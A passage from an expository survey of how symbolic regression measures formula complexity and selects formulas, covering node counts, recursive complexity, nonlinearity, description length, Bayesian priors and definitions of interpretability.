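| Weighted count, added up | 10 | 15 |
| Weighted count, multiplied through | 27 | 15 |
| Recursive complexity | 65,536 | 29 |
| Order of nonlinearity, for x from 1 to 4 | 135 | 17 |

The sum of subtree sizes, also known as visitation length or expressional complexity, is calculated by counting the nodes in the branch that starts at each node and adding up the counts. For the nested formula, the sum is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Between two trees with the same number of nodes, the flatter one has a lower sum and so counts as simpler.

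Weighted counts give each symbol a cost. The table uses 1 for a variable or a plus, 2 for a multiplication and 3 for each of the three functions. Simply adding the costs can never make the nested formula the more complex one, because the other formula contains the same three functions and more besides. Aldeia describes a version in which each operation multiplies its cost by the total for everything beneath it:

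C(node) = cost of the node · (sum of C over its branches)

Nesting now adds a lot to the score, and the ranking reverses. But if each function counts as 2 instead of 3, the scores are 8 and 10, and the nested formula is again the simpler one. The weights are supposed to reflect how hard each operation is to understand, but the developer sets them.

Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, penalise nesting much more heavily. In their recursive complexity, a constant scores 1 and a variable 2. Addition adds the scores of its parts, and multiplication adds 1 to each part's score and then multiplies them. Squares and square roots square the score, while a sine, exponential or logarithm raises 2 to the power of the score. In e^(sin √x), the score starts at 2 for x and rises to 4 with the square root, 16 with the sine and 65,536 with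 the exponential. (The printed rule cubes the score for a square root, which would give about 10⁷⁷, but the worked example squares it.) Kommenda and colleagues consider 7x² + 3x + 5 easier to interpret than this formula, and it scores only 17 despite having nine nodes.

Vladislavleva's order of nonlinearity measures how sharply a formula can bend, using the degree of a polynomial that approximates it. A constant scores 0 and a variable scores 1. A sum gets the highest score among its parts, and a product gets the total of their scores. Applying a function such as sine multiplies the score of its argument by n, the lowest degree at which a Chebyshev polynomial (a standard type of approximation) matches the function to a set precision over the range of values it receives. Division is scored as multiplication by a reciprocal, with 1/x treated as a function.

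Approximating √x to within one millionth for x between 1 and 4 requires a polynomial of degree 9. The sine then takes inputs from 1 to 2 and requires degree 5, and the exponential takes inputs from 0.84 to 1 and requires degree 3. The nested formula therefore scores 9 · 5 · 3 = 135. When the functions are side by side, the exponential requires degree 9, the square root 9 and the sine 8, so the score is the larger of 9 and 9 + 8, which is 17.

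This measure can distinguish formulas that all the symbol counts treat as equal. For x between 0 and 4, e^(sin x) scores 63 and sin(e^x) scores 430, though each has three nodes. The scores are deliberate overestimates, since a single polynomial of degree 76 can approximate sin(e^x). The scores also depend on the data. If x can reach zero, no polynomial up to the permitted degree of 100 approximates √x closely enough, so both formulas in the table would get the maximum score of 10,000.

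Aldeia notes that few programs have adopted the order of nonlinearity, although researchers still use the idea. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) applies it to target functions and finished programs, but does not use it as a selection criterion.

### The count depends on the vocabulary

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes a common worry that judgements of simplicity are vague and subjective. Two people who count the nodes of the same tree get the same number, which addresses part of this worry, but the tree itself depends on the choice of primitives. Kepler's law has three nodes when written as a^1.5, four as a·√a and six as √(a·a·a). Vladislavleva's program builds the exponent into the power operator, so the law has only two nodes. Similarly, a + b + c + d has seven nodes if plus joins two terms and five if it can join four.

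These differences affect which formulas stay on the Pareto front. With a power operator, Kepler's law has the same number of nodes as the straight line 2.83·a and a much smaller error, so the line drops off the front.

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, provides an extreme case. The operator

eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y

together with the constant 1 is enough to build every function on a scientific calculator. In the usual notation, x + 1 and e^(e^x) have three nodes each. In eml notation e^(e^x) takes 5 symbols and x + 1 takes 19. Multiplying two variables takes 17 symbols, fewer than the 19 for adding them.

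The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the conciseness of a theory's principles, which it calls elegance, from the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates, and says elegance is harder to define. One difficulty is that conciseness depends on the language used. In a version of Nelson Goodman's example, "grue" means green until 2050 and blue afterwards, so "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". Similarly, the ten-node tanh formula that fits the planets but fails for Uranus shrinks to two nodes, k(a), if the vocabulary includes a primitive k that stands for the whole formula.

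One reply appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This length depends on the programming language, but between any two universal languages (those able to express every computation) it differs by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. The constant hardly matters for a large enough object.

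Formulas are too short for the theorem to help. Neighbouring formulas on the planetary front differ by one or two nodes, whereas spelling out plus and times in eml notation takes 36 symbols. The eml notation is not a universal language and has no abbreviations, so a writer must spell out plus at every use. But even a language that let the writer define each operation once would add dozens of symbols to a four-node formula. Two universal languages could therefore rank all the formulas on the front differently without violating the theorem.

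Node counts are comparable only between formulas written with the same primitives. The choice of primitives has to be justified by something other than the count, such as the functions that people in a field already use and understand.

### Simplifying before counting

Even with fixed primitives, the same function can be written in many ways, so programs often simplify a formula before counting its nodes. This reduces a·√a + (a − a) to a·√a, which has 4 nodes. But the count depends on which form the software treats as simple. For example, (a + b)·(a + b) has 7 nodes, while its expanded form, a·a + 2·a·b + b·b, has 13. No software can guarantee that it has found the shortest version, because no algorithm recognises every pair of equal formulas.

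Banzhaf and Bakurov simplify numerically instead. Their method computes the output of every branch of a tree on the training data and looks for branches with identical outputs. It then replaces the largest such branch with the smallest equivalent one and repeats. This can find simplifications that algebraic rules miss, but agreement on the training data does not prove that two branches are equal. For example, |a| and a always agree on the planetary table because every distance is positive. A looser setting also merges branches whose outputs are close, which shrinks the formula further but may make it predict worse on new data.

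Aldeia applies a similar idea during the search, grouping expressions with similar predictions and replacing them with the shortest in each group, and reports simpler and more accurate models. Cranmer delays simplification in PySR because redundant formulas can lead to good ones, and the same reasoning applies here.

Simplifying an expression can also change its complexity score. For x between 1 and 2, Vladislavleva's measure gives x²/x² a score of 12, x/x a score of 6 and the constant 1 a score of 0, although all three are the same function. These differences are intentional, because they push the search towards the shorter forms, but simplifying before scoring would remove them.

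### What happens when a search uses each measure

Vladislavleva used nine problems to test whether short formulas are also well-behaved, running each search 50 times and keeping 50 formulas per run. One version of the search minimised error and the sum of subtree sizes, another minimised error and the order of nonlinearity, and a third alternated between the two complexity measures. The test data extended slightly beyond the training range.

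| Second objective | Formulas with huge or undefined test errors, by problem | Average sum of subtree sizes, by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of subtree sizes | 15–55% | 85–141 |
| Order of nonlinearity | 5–28% | 195–348 |
| Alternating | 8–24% | 93–155 |

Penalising size produced compact formulas that often failed just outside the training range. Penalising nonlinearity reduced these failures on every problem but made the formulas roughly twice as large or larger. Alternating between the two penalties gave most of the benefit of both. *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure* (Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog, 2009) draws the same conclusion about extrapolation from all nine problems. The smoother formulas are easier to read than their sizes suggest, because many looked short once algebra software had combined their constants.

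Kommenda and colleagues compared four choices of second objective on nine problems, again with 50 runs each and a limit of 100 nodes. The most accurate formulas averaged 21 to 61 nodes when the search penalised node count, and 47 to 86 when it penalised recursive complexity. On a sum of products of ten variables, recursive complexity gave the lowest test error, 0.30 of the variance against 0.46 to 0.56 for the other objectives. On the two problems with the most complicated true formulas, it did far worse than node count, with average errors of 5.5 and 0.82 against 0.05 and 0.02. A few runs with enormous errors probably dominate those averages, but penalising complicated functions is a handicap when the true formula contains many of them.

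In *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Burlacu, Kronberger and colleagues (2019) added another objective, diversity, which rewards a formula for sharing few branches with the rest of the population. They tested 19 set-ups on four artificial and two real problems, running each 50 times with a limit of 50 nodes. The table shows the results for NSGA-II and for ordinary genetic programming. The middle column is for the ten-variable problem that Kommenda and colleagues used.

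| Objectives besides accuracy | Median rank on test data (of 19) | Test R², ten-variable problem | Average nodes on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary genetic programming) | 18 | 0.50 | – |
| Node count | 14 | 0.47 | 19 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 13 | 0.52 | 19 |
| Recursive complexity | 10 | 0.73 | 21 |
| Diversity | 10 | 0.83 | 32 |
| Node count and diversity | 5 | 0.84 | 21 |
| Sum of subtree sizes and diversity | 5 | 0.84 | 21 |
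| Recursive complexity and diversity | 6 | 0.83 | 22 |

Penalising size alone helped little, and on the ten-variable problem node count did slightly worse than no penalty. Adding diversity fixed this with almost no increase in length, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that simple formulas displace the others. With diversity included, the choice of size measure hardly affected accuracy. The ranks exaggerate the differences, since on most of the other problems the test R² varied by less than 0.08 between set-ups.

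Burlacu and colleagues found that searches penalising recursive complexity produced formulas of similar length to searches penalising node count, but with far less nesting of complicated functions, a difference that node counts alone would not show.

Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, also judged how readable the formulas were. They tested eight measures on six real datasets, with 30 runs per combination. Five counted nodes, levels, subtree sizes, operators or distinct variables. Two counted only operators outside ordinary arithmetic, such as sines; one counted all of them, and the other counted those nested directly inside one another. The eighth was a score derived from people's answers about formulas. Two other set-ups used several measures at once as separate objectives.

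The effect on accuracy varied by dataset. On two datasets of 372 rows and 107 variables, no measure increased the test error. On a dataset about aircraft wing noise, the average test error rose from 6.5 with no penalty to 9.7 with node count and 15.5 with the sum of subtree sizes. Some of the best formulas from that dataset contained no variables, so they predicted the same noise level for every wing. The shortest possible formula is a constant, so a strong enough penalty on size leads to one.

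Counting only the non-arithmetic operators caused the opposite problem, because the search could pile up additions and multiplications without penalty until the formulas were too big to analyse. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues most often preferred the formulas from a set-up that separately penalised nodes, operators, non-arithmetic operators and nested non-arithmetic operators. It supplied a preferred formula on four of the six datasets. The researchers compared the best formula from each set-up themselves, without simplifying it or asking other readers.

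## Simplicity as a reason to believe a formula

There are two reasons to prefer a simple formula. It may be more likely to be true, or at least to predict new data well, and it may be easier to read. The first reason concerns only the formula and the data, not the reader. Statisticians have made it precise enough to calculate how much an extra symbol must improve accuracy to be worth including. But the calculation sometimes selects formulas that hardly anyone could read.

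### A formula's length in bits

Suppose someone wants to send the output column of a table to a colleague who already has the inputs. The sender could send every value, or send a formula, its constants and the errors it leaves, which let the colleague rebuild the column exactly. The length of this second message is the description length. According to the minimum description length principle, the best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

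Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, work out the length of each part.

The formula's form comes first. If its tree has k nodes and uses n distinct symbols, counting all fitted constants as one symbol, each node takes log₂ n bits, for a total of k·log₂ n. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the bits needed to tell the colleague which symbols are in use.

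Stating a constant θ to the nearest multiple of some step Δ takes log₂(|θ|/Δ) bits, plus one bit for the sign. A larger step saves bits but makes the predictions worse. The best compromise is Δ = √(12/I), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the fit deteriorates as the constant moves away from its best value. Since I grows in proportion to the number of data points, four times as much data justifies one more bit per constant.

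Finally, the errors take −log₂ 𝓛 bits, where the likelihood 𝓛 is the probability of the measured outputs under the formula. For bell-shaped errors with standard deviation σ, −ln 𝓛 is the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a term that is the same for every formula. Multiplying −ln 𝓛 by 1.44 converts it from nats to bits.

Adding the parts gives the score that Bartlett and colleagues use, in nats:

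L = −log 𝓛 + k·log n + Σ log c + Σ (log |θ| + ½·log I) − (p/2)·log 3

Here p is the number of fitted constants, and each c is a whole number introduced by algebraic simplification, such as the 2 in 2x. The last term contains the sign bits and the 12 from the rounding step. The formula omits the average loss from rounding, which is half a nat per constant.

Suppose a cellar's temperature rises and falls by 1 °C around a steady average each day, and a thermometer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The candidate formulas are T = c and T = c + sin x, where x is the time of day as an angle. The first has one node and one symbol, so its form takes no bits. The second has four nodes and four symbols, at 2 bits per node, so its form takes 8 bits. The constant c takes the same number of bits in both. The sine therefore adds 8 bits to the formula, but it saves an average of 0.04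 bits per reading when readings are spread evenly over the day.

| Readings | Cost of the sine (bits) | Saving on errors (bits) | Net saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| 200 | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 40.1 | 32.1 |

With 20 readings, the shorter formula scores better, although it is false. If the size of the wave is unknown, the second formula becomes T = c + d·sin x, whose form takes 13.9 bits. With 1,000 readings, d takes another 2.1 bits, but the term still easily saves more bits than it adds. With 20 readings, the best rounding step for d is 3.3 °C, more than three times the size of the wave. In such cases Bartlett and colleagues set the constant to zero, which removes the term.

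They applied their program, ESR, to the expansion of the universe. The standard model of cosmology predicts H² = θ₀ + θ₁·x³, where H is the expansion rate and x is the factor by which the universe has stretched since the observed light left its source. ESR compared this law with every formula of up to ten nodes that it could build from eight primitives. There were 5.2 million of these, or 134,234 without the duplicates it recognised. On 32 measurements, the law ranked 39th.

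| Formula for H² | Errors (nats) | Form (nats) | Constants (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ·x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀ + θ₁·x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

The standard law fits slightly better but takes much longer to state. To see whether this counts against the law, Bartlett and colleagues simulated measurements from a universe that obeys it exactly. With today's errors of about 20 per cent, the true law would need roughly 1,000 measurements to rank first. With half the error it would need a few hundred, and with errors of 5 per cent, ten would be enough. Its 39th place is therefore to be expected even if the law is true. A short description length shows that a formula is economical for the data at hand, and more data can reverse the ranking.

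### Probabilities for formulas

The same trade-off follows from probability theory. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, give every formula m a probability in the light of the data D:

P(m | D) ∝ P(m) · ∫ P(D | m, θ) · P(θ | m) dθ

P(m) is the prior, the formula's probability before anyone looks at the data. The integral averages the fit over all the values the constants θ might have, instead of taking only the best ones. A formula with many constants can usually fit well somewhere, but it also has many more ways to fit badly, and this lowers its average. When the data determine the constants well, the result is approximately

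−log P(m | D) = BIC/2 − log P(m) + a constant, with BIC = −2·log 𝓛 + (p + 1)·log N

BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, N is the number of data points, and the extra 1 accounts for the unknown size of the errors. In the left-hand equation, the first two terms on the right side form a description length, so the most probable formula also has the shortest description. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) shows that ESR's score is effectively the same, with a prior in which each extra bit needed to encode a formula's form halves its prior probability. Under this interpretation, the 7.12-nat difference between the two expansion formulas makes the shorter one 1,240 times as probable.

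Leaving out the prior would bias the method toward larger formulas. If every tree in the planetary example were equally probable, the true formula would be 900 times as likely to have eight nodes as four, because there are 900 times as many trees with eight nodes.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo learn their prior from formulas on Wikipedia. They count how many times each operation occurs per formula, and then choose the least committal prior that reproduces the average counts and their spread:

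P(m) ∝ exp[−Σ (α·n + β·n²)]

The sum runs over the operations, n is the number of times the formula uses each one, and α and β are weights that penalize rare operations much more than common ones. Their program, the Bayesian machine scientist, explores formulas by making small random changes to a formula's tree, and it spends most of its time on probable formulas.

They set four requirements for any selection rule. It must derive a formula's plausibility from rigorous arguments and explicit assumptions. It must combine fit and complexity in one number, with no weight for the user to tune. The probability that it selects the true formula must approach one as the data grow without limit. And it must account for uncertainty about which formula is right.

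The Bayesian approach meets all four on its own terms, but the third applies only if the true formula is among the candidates. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes this point about both BIC and description length. That assumption is safe for a benchmark but doubtful for house prices. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also call their approach optimal because no other method can do better on average, which holds if true formulas are drawn from the prior. They add that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This is a good reason to have some prior, but it does not favour one made from Wikipedia over any other.

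### When noise hides the true formula

Noise can make the true formula impossible to identify, however good the selection rule. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas with two inputs, added noise, and checked whether any formula had a shorter description than the true one. For one formula, they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula had the shortest description for every dataset when the noise was below about 0.6. Above 2, another formula had a shorter description for almost every dataset, and at still higher levels the formulas with the shortest descriptions were mostly trivial ones, such as a constant.

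The change is fairly abrupt, and a simple comparison predicts where it happens. The true formula has to beat a constant, which costs almost nothing to state. For 100 data points or more, the two descriptions are equally long when the standard deviation of the noise is about

s = √( V·N / (2Δ_M + (p − 1)·log N) )

V is the variance of the true formula's output, and Δ_M is the number of extra nats its form takes. In the cellar example, V is ½, Δ_M is 5.5 nats (8 bits) and p is 1. The limit is then 3 °C for 200 readings and 6.7 °C for 1,000. The first figure matches the break-even point in the table above. Tolerating twice the noise requires about four times as much data. The actual limit can be lower, because another formula may score better than the true one at a lower noise level than the constant does.

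Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that beyond this limit no method can learn the true formula from the data alone. Knowledge from outside the data can move the limit, because it depends on the prior through Δ_M. Someone with a good reason to expect a daily wave, for example, would give the sine a higher prior and find it in noisier data. But every prior ranks some wrong formula first before any data are seen, so every prior has a limit.

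The method predicts almost as well as possible when the noise is either far below the limit, where it finds the true formula, or far above it, where the noise is so large that using the wrong formula adds little to the error. Its predictions were worst, relative to the noise, near the limit. A neural network trained on the same data predicted as well at high noise, but its error stopped falling as the noise became small, because it could not interpolate perfectly between the points. Finding the true formula therefore gave better predictions than the network only when the data had little noise.

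### Choosing one formula from the front

The most common automatic rules for choosing from a Pareto front are these, with the lowest value winning for all but the last:

| Rule | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| AIC (Akaike information criterion) | −2·log 𝓛 + 2p |
| AICc (corrected for small samples) | AIC + 2p(p + 1)/(N − p − 1) |
| BIC | −2·log 𝓛 + p·log N |
| Description length | errors + form + constants |
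| PySR's score | drop in log error per added node |

According to *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, AIC estimates how well a formula will predict new data, while BIC is used to identify the most plausible formula, assuming the true one is among the candidates. Neither accounts for a formula's form, so two formulas with one constant each get the same penalty, even if one is a straight line and the other nests five exponentials. Bartlett and colleagues consider both criteria unsuitable for symbolic regression for this reason.

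The rules give different results even for the six planets. The table gives description lengths for the formulas on the front in the first section, with error size estimated separately for each formula. The bits for errors are relative to the best-fitting formula.

| Formula for T | Form (bits) | Constants (bits) | Errors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 2.83·a | 4.8 | 3.1 | 39.2 | 47.1 |
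| a·√a | 6.3 | 0 | 12.9 | 19.3 |
| 0.993·a·√a | 12.0 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 24.3 |
| a·(√a − 0.00246·a) | 18.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 21.2 |

Description length selects Kepler's law by 2 bits. AIC, AICc and BIC all select the eight-node formula, because they penalize its constant but not its extra operations. PySR's score is highest for Kepler's law, but its default setting first discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, which here leaves only the eight-node formula.

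The 2-bit lead of Kepler's formula depends on how accurate the analyst assumes the table to be. If the assumed accuracy were about 0.01 years, the formula's error on Saturn alone would add over 400 bits to its total, and the eight-node formula would score much better. None of the rules selects 0.993·a·√a, which predicts Uranus and Neptune best.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found a more basic fault in PySR's default rule. They generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, at three sample sizes and four noise levels. The Bayesian program identified the constant in all 12 cases, while PySR did so in none. The rule can never select a constant because the score measures improvement over the next simpler formula, and a constant has none. Users who suspect that the inputs have no effect therefore need to look at the whole front.

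Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*. They generated 100 noisy data points from each of seven known formulas. They then made 100 rivals for each formula by replacing a random branch and refitting the constants, and kept only rivals that fitted the noisy data better than the original. Finally, they ranked the whole pool by each selection rule and recorded the true formula's position.

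| Rule | Mean rank of the true formula | Median | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| AICc | 7.4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Bootstrap | 31.7 | 27 | 7 | 74 |
| Training error alone | 61.7 | 77 | 21 | 91 |

The bootstrap refits each formula 200 times to data with fresh simulated noise and penalises formulas whose predictions follow the noise. It was by far the slowest of the six methods and did much worse than the simple penalties.

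Soltani and colleagues recommend description length, with BIC as second choice. Description length also gave the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven problems. But its lead over BIC in finding the true formula is small, since BIC ranked that formula higher on four of the seven. More importantly, no rule ranked the true formula first on any problem, so a user who kept only the top formula would always have been wrong. The design favors strict rules, because every rival formula overfits by construction and the tests rarely reveal when a rule is too strict. All the rules except the bootstrap and plain training error also used the true noise level, which users seldom know.

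Results on real data were less encouraging. In *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) ran PySR on 20 real datasets and measured how well each selection rule's ranking of formulas agreed with their test error. None of the rules they compared (training error, AIC, BIC, description length and PySR's score) was consistently reliable. Rules that mainly reward accuracy often selected formulas that overfit, stricter rules could select ones that underfit, and PySR's score was unstable across datasets. Soltani and colleagues suggest that real errors may not follow the bell curve the rules assume, or that the different ways of producing candidate formulas matter.

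The choice of rule can still change a program's ranking. Operon came fourth in a 2022 competition. *GECCO2022 symbolic regression competition* reports that it got the best overall score when its developers reran the artificial problems and chose from the front by description length. These problems had known formulas, like those of Soltani and colleagues, so this result is also evidence about the favourable case.

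### Truth, familiarity and readability

Desmond applied ESR to cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. The task was to find a formula for the energy of the field φ that drove it. The formula with the shortest description was

exp(−exp(exp(exp φ)))

Desmond calls the formula's structure "byzantine" and doubts that it comes from any sensible physical theory. Yet its form takes only 9.5 bits, because the reciprocal of four nested exponentials has six nodes and only three distinct symbols. A straight line, c + d·x, takes 10 bits, not counting its constants. The measure is working as designed, since repeating a symbol adds few bits to a message, but the repetition makes the formula hard for a reader, who has to work out what four nested exponentials do to φ.

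A prior that favours familiar formulas could help, but the Wikipedia prior counts operations without regard to their arrangement, so it gives sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) the same probability. In *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023), Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira therefore borrowed a method from language processing that learns which operations tend to occur together. Desmond applied it to inflation, training it on a catalogue of nearly all the published theories. With one set of primitives, the top-ranked formula was now θ₀·(θ₁ + (log φ)²), which looks much more like something a physicist would write.

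A prior learned from formulas in textbooks and encyclopedias may favor true formulas, because most of the published ones have survived testing and their common patterns may reflect how nature works. Sums of sines, for example, are common in oscillating systems, while nested sines are rare. But people also write down the formulas they can derive, teach and solve by hand, and a prior learned from their writing picks up these preferences too. The inflation catalogue is an especially clear case. Its theories are rivals, and at most one of them describes our universe, so what they have in common is mainly evidence about what theorists propose.

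The data could in principle correct a misleading prior, because each measurement adds weight to the likelihood but not to the prior. Inflation offers effectively three numbers to fit, so there the prior determines almost everything. With plentiful data the prior hardly matters, so it no longer keeps the formula familiar. The formula may also become longer, because the number of terms that the data can justify keeps growing with the dataset, even though a person can follow only so many. A million readings from the cellar would justify including a daily wave of only 0.03 °C, along with many other small effects.

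Noise also makes it difficult to choose one formula, because near the limit of what the data can reveal, many different formulas have almost the same description length. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this is usual with real data. For prediction, they advise averaging over the formulas in proportion to their probability. The average generally predicts better than the single most probable formula, but it combines many equations that may contradict one another about how the system works, and nobody can read it as a single formula.

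## What it takes to understand a formula

Understanding a formula depends on the reader, so it needs a different kind of definition from description length, which a computer can calculate without any information about the reader. Research on symbolic regression seldom gives such a definition. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews this research and related work on equation discovery. Most researchers in both fields equate interpretability, their usual word for understandability, with having few terms, and they usually leave this definition implicit.

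### Four definitions

The least demanding definition of understanding a formula is that someone can write it down. Every result of symbolic regression meets this definition, but so does a neural network, which would then also count as understood. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) points out that each unit of a network computes a short equation, and that the meaning disappears only because there are thousands or millions of units.

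The next two definitions come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and constants and work through every calculation to a prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He adds that a large model can still need little work for any one prediction. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, may contain 1,023 questions but need only ten of them for any one case.

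A model is decomposable if each input, constant and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. In a linear formula, for example, a coefficient is the strength of the association between one input and the output. This definition rules out anonymous inputs and inputs that analysts have engineered so heavily that they mean nothing to a reader.

Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model leads to a unique solution. They have no such proof for genetic programming, yet it can return a formula as plain as Kepler's law, so algorithmic transparency is a poor guide to whether anyone can read the result.

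The fourth definition comes from two philosophers of science, de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context, as quoted in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone with some practice with square roots can see from T = a·√a, without doing any arithmetic, that the outer planets take longer to orbit and move more slowly, because the period grows faster than the distance. As *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses, intelligibility in this sense is not an intrinsic property of a theory, so standards can vary between scientific communities.

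### Four hard examples

Anyone can write down the four formulas in this table. On the other definitions they differ.

| Formula | Node count | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Consequences visible without exact calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(sin(cot x)) | 4 | yes, with a calculator | no | hardly any, without training |
| c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂ + … + c₃₀·x₃₀ | 119 | barely | yes | yes, for a change in one input |
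| x → r·x·(1 − x), repeated | 7 | one step only | yes | for some values of r |
| x₁₇/x₄ | 3 | yes | no | about the numbers only |

Few people could guess the values of the first formula, even though it has as many nodes as Kepler's law and a calculator evaluates it in three steps. At x = 0.10 it gives −0.49, at x = 0.11 it gives 0.35, and between 0.1 and 0.01 it swings up and down about 14 times. It is also hard to explain part by part. A sine turns an angle into a ratio, but the outer sine here takes a ratio as its input, and it is unclear what the sine of a ratio would mean.

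A mathematician can see more, for instance that the values repeat every π and never go beyond ±0.84. For x between 1.1 and 2.0, the formula stays within 0.01 of the straight line 1.571 − x, so a reader who needs only that range would be much better off with the line.

The 30-term sum could be a formula for house prices, with terms for floor area, garden size and so on. A prediction takes 30 multiplications and 29 additions, which is tedious, and nobody can hold the whole sum in mind, but each term is clear. If the coefficient for floor area is 2,000, ten more square metres add 20,000 to a house's price, whatever its other features. A reader still has to do the whole sum to find out whether a particular house is expensive.

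Even the clear terms need careful interpretation. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, a coefficient in the long sum describes what an input adds when the other 29 are in the model, and it can change sign if the analyst drops one of them.

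The logistic map, rx(1 − x), is a simple model of a population. x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, r is the growth rate, and 1 − x is the room left to grow. The formula gives next year's population, which becomes the new x. Every part has a meaning and a single step is easy to calculate, but the long-run behaviour isn't obvious from the formula. With r = 2, the population settles at 0.5. With r = 3.2, it ends up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80. With r = 4, a population that starts at 0.300 is at 0.04 after ten years, while one that starts at 0.301 is at 0.62.

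For r = 4 there is even an exact formula for the population after n years:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀)

The formula hardly helps with prediction, because its factor 2ⁿ doubles any error in the starting angle every year. A trained reader can tell from r whether the population will settle, alternate or behave chaotically. This partly meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion, since the kind of behaviour is a characteristic consequence, but nobody can tell the population in year 50 just by reading the equation.

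In the last example, x₁₇ and x₄ are columns in an anonymous table. A reader can easily do the division and see that doubling x₄ halves the result, but can't say what has halved or whether that is plausible. If the columns were distance and time, the same tree would be the formula for speed. If they were Planck's constant and momentum, it would be de Broglie's formula for the wavelength of a particle, λ = h/p, which few people other than physicists find simple.

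*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges simulatability and decomposability in levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. But by Lipton's definitions, x₁₇/x₄ is simulatable and not decomposable. One could keep the levels by requiring a person who simulates a model to know what its parts mean, but then correct answers to arithmetic questions would no longer show that a model is simulatable.

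### What size can stand in for

Of the three stricter definitions, formula size fits simulatability best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression as pursuing simulatability through short formulas. This makes sense for single predictions, because someone working one out has to carry out every operation in the tree. Size is a poor guide to the other two definitions. The longest formula in the table is decomposable, although the two shortest are not. Aldeia suggests that formulas above roughly 10 or 20 nodes may strain readers, a limit that would exclude only the 30-term sum among the four formulas.

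The logistic map also shows that size depends on what one counts. The rule has seven nodes, but x occurs twice in it, so writing out two years as a single formula takes 19 nodes, and writing out ten takes 6,139. A tiny formula applied repeatedly can take much more work per prediction than a large decision tree.

*Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) questions whether penalising length is the best way to get transparent formulas. It proposes building formulas from curves that the program learns from the data, and forbids putting one curve inside another, which would rule out anything like sin(sin(cot x)). It advises against imposing this ban on ordinary symbolic regression, which needs nesting because its fixed list of functions is so limited.

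*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures interpretability by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a model, rather than by the model's size. One such question is what change to a rejected application would have reversed the decision. Under standard assumptions, these questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for a generalised kind of decision tree, which matches the common opinion that trees are easier to interpret. The measure concerns work for a computer, and the paper does not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. But it captures a difference that node counts miss. In the 30-term sum, the coefficients show at a glance which inputs to change, while in a chaotic population model one has to calculate the effect of even a small change to the starting value year by year.

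None of these measures accounts for the reader's training. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) warns that even fairly small formulas can be hard for experts in other subjects who lack a strong mathematical background. It proposes adding a plain-language explanation written by a language model, then translating it back into a formula to check that it matches the original.

### Räz on why simple models are readable

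Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what makes models interpretable, starting from those that textbooks already call interpretable. Philosophers who write about interpretability usually start from neural networks and ask what is missing. Räz deliberately considers only whether people can grasp the function that a trained model computes, not how training produced it or whether it is true of the world. People grasp a function to the extent that they can reason about it, for instance by working out how the output responds to a changed input or by picturing its graph.

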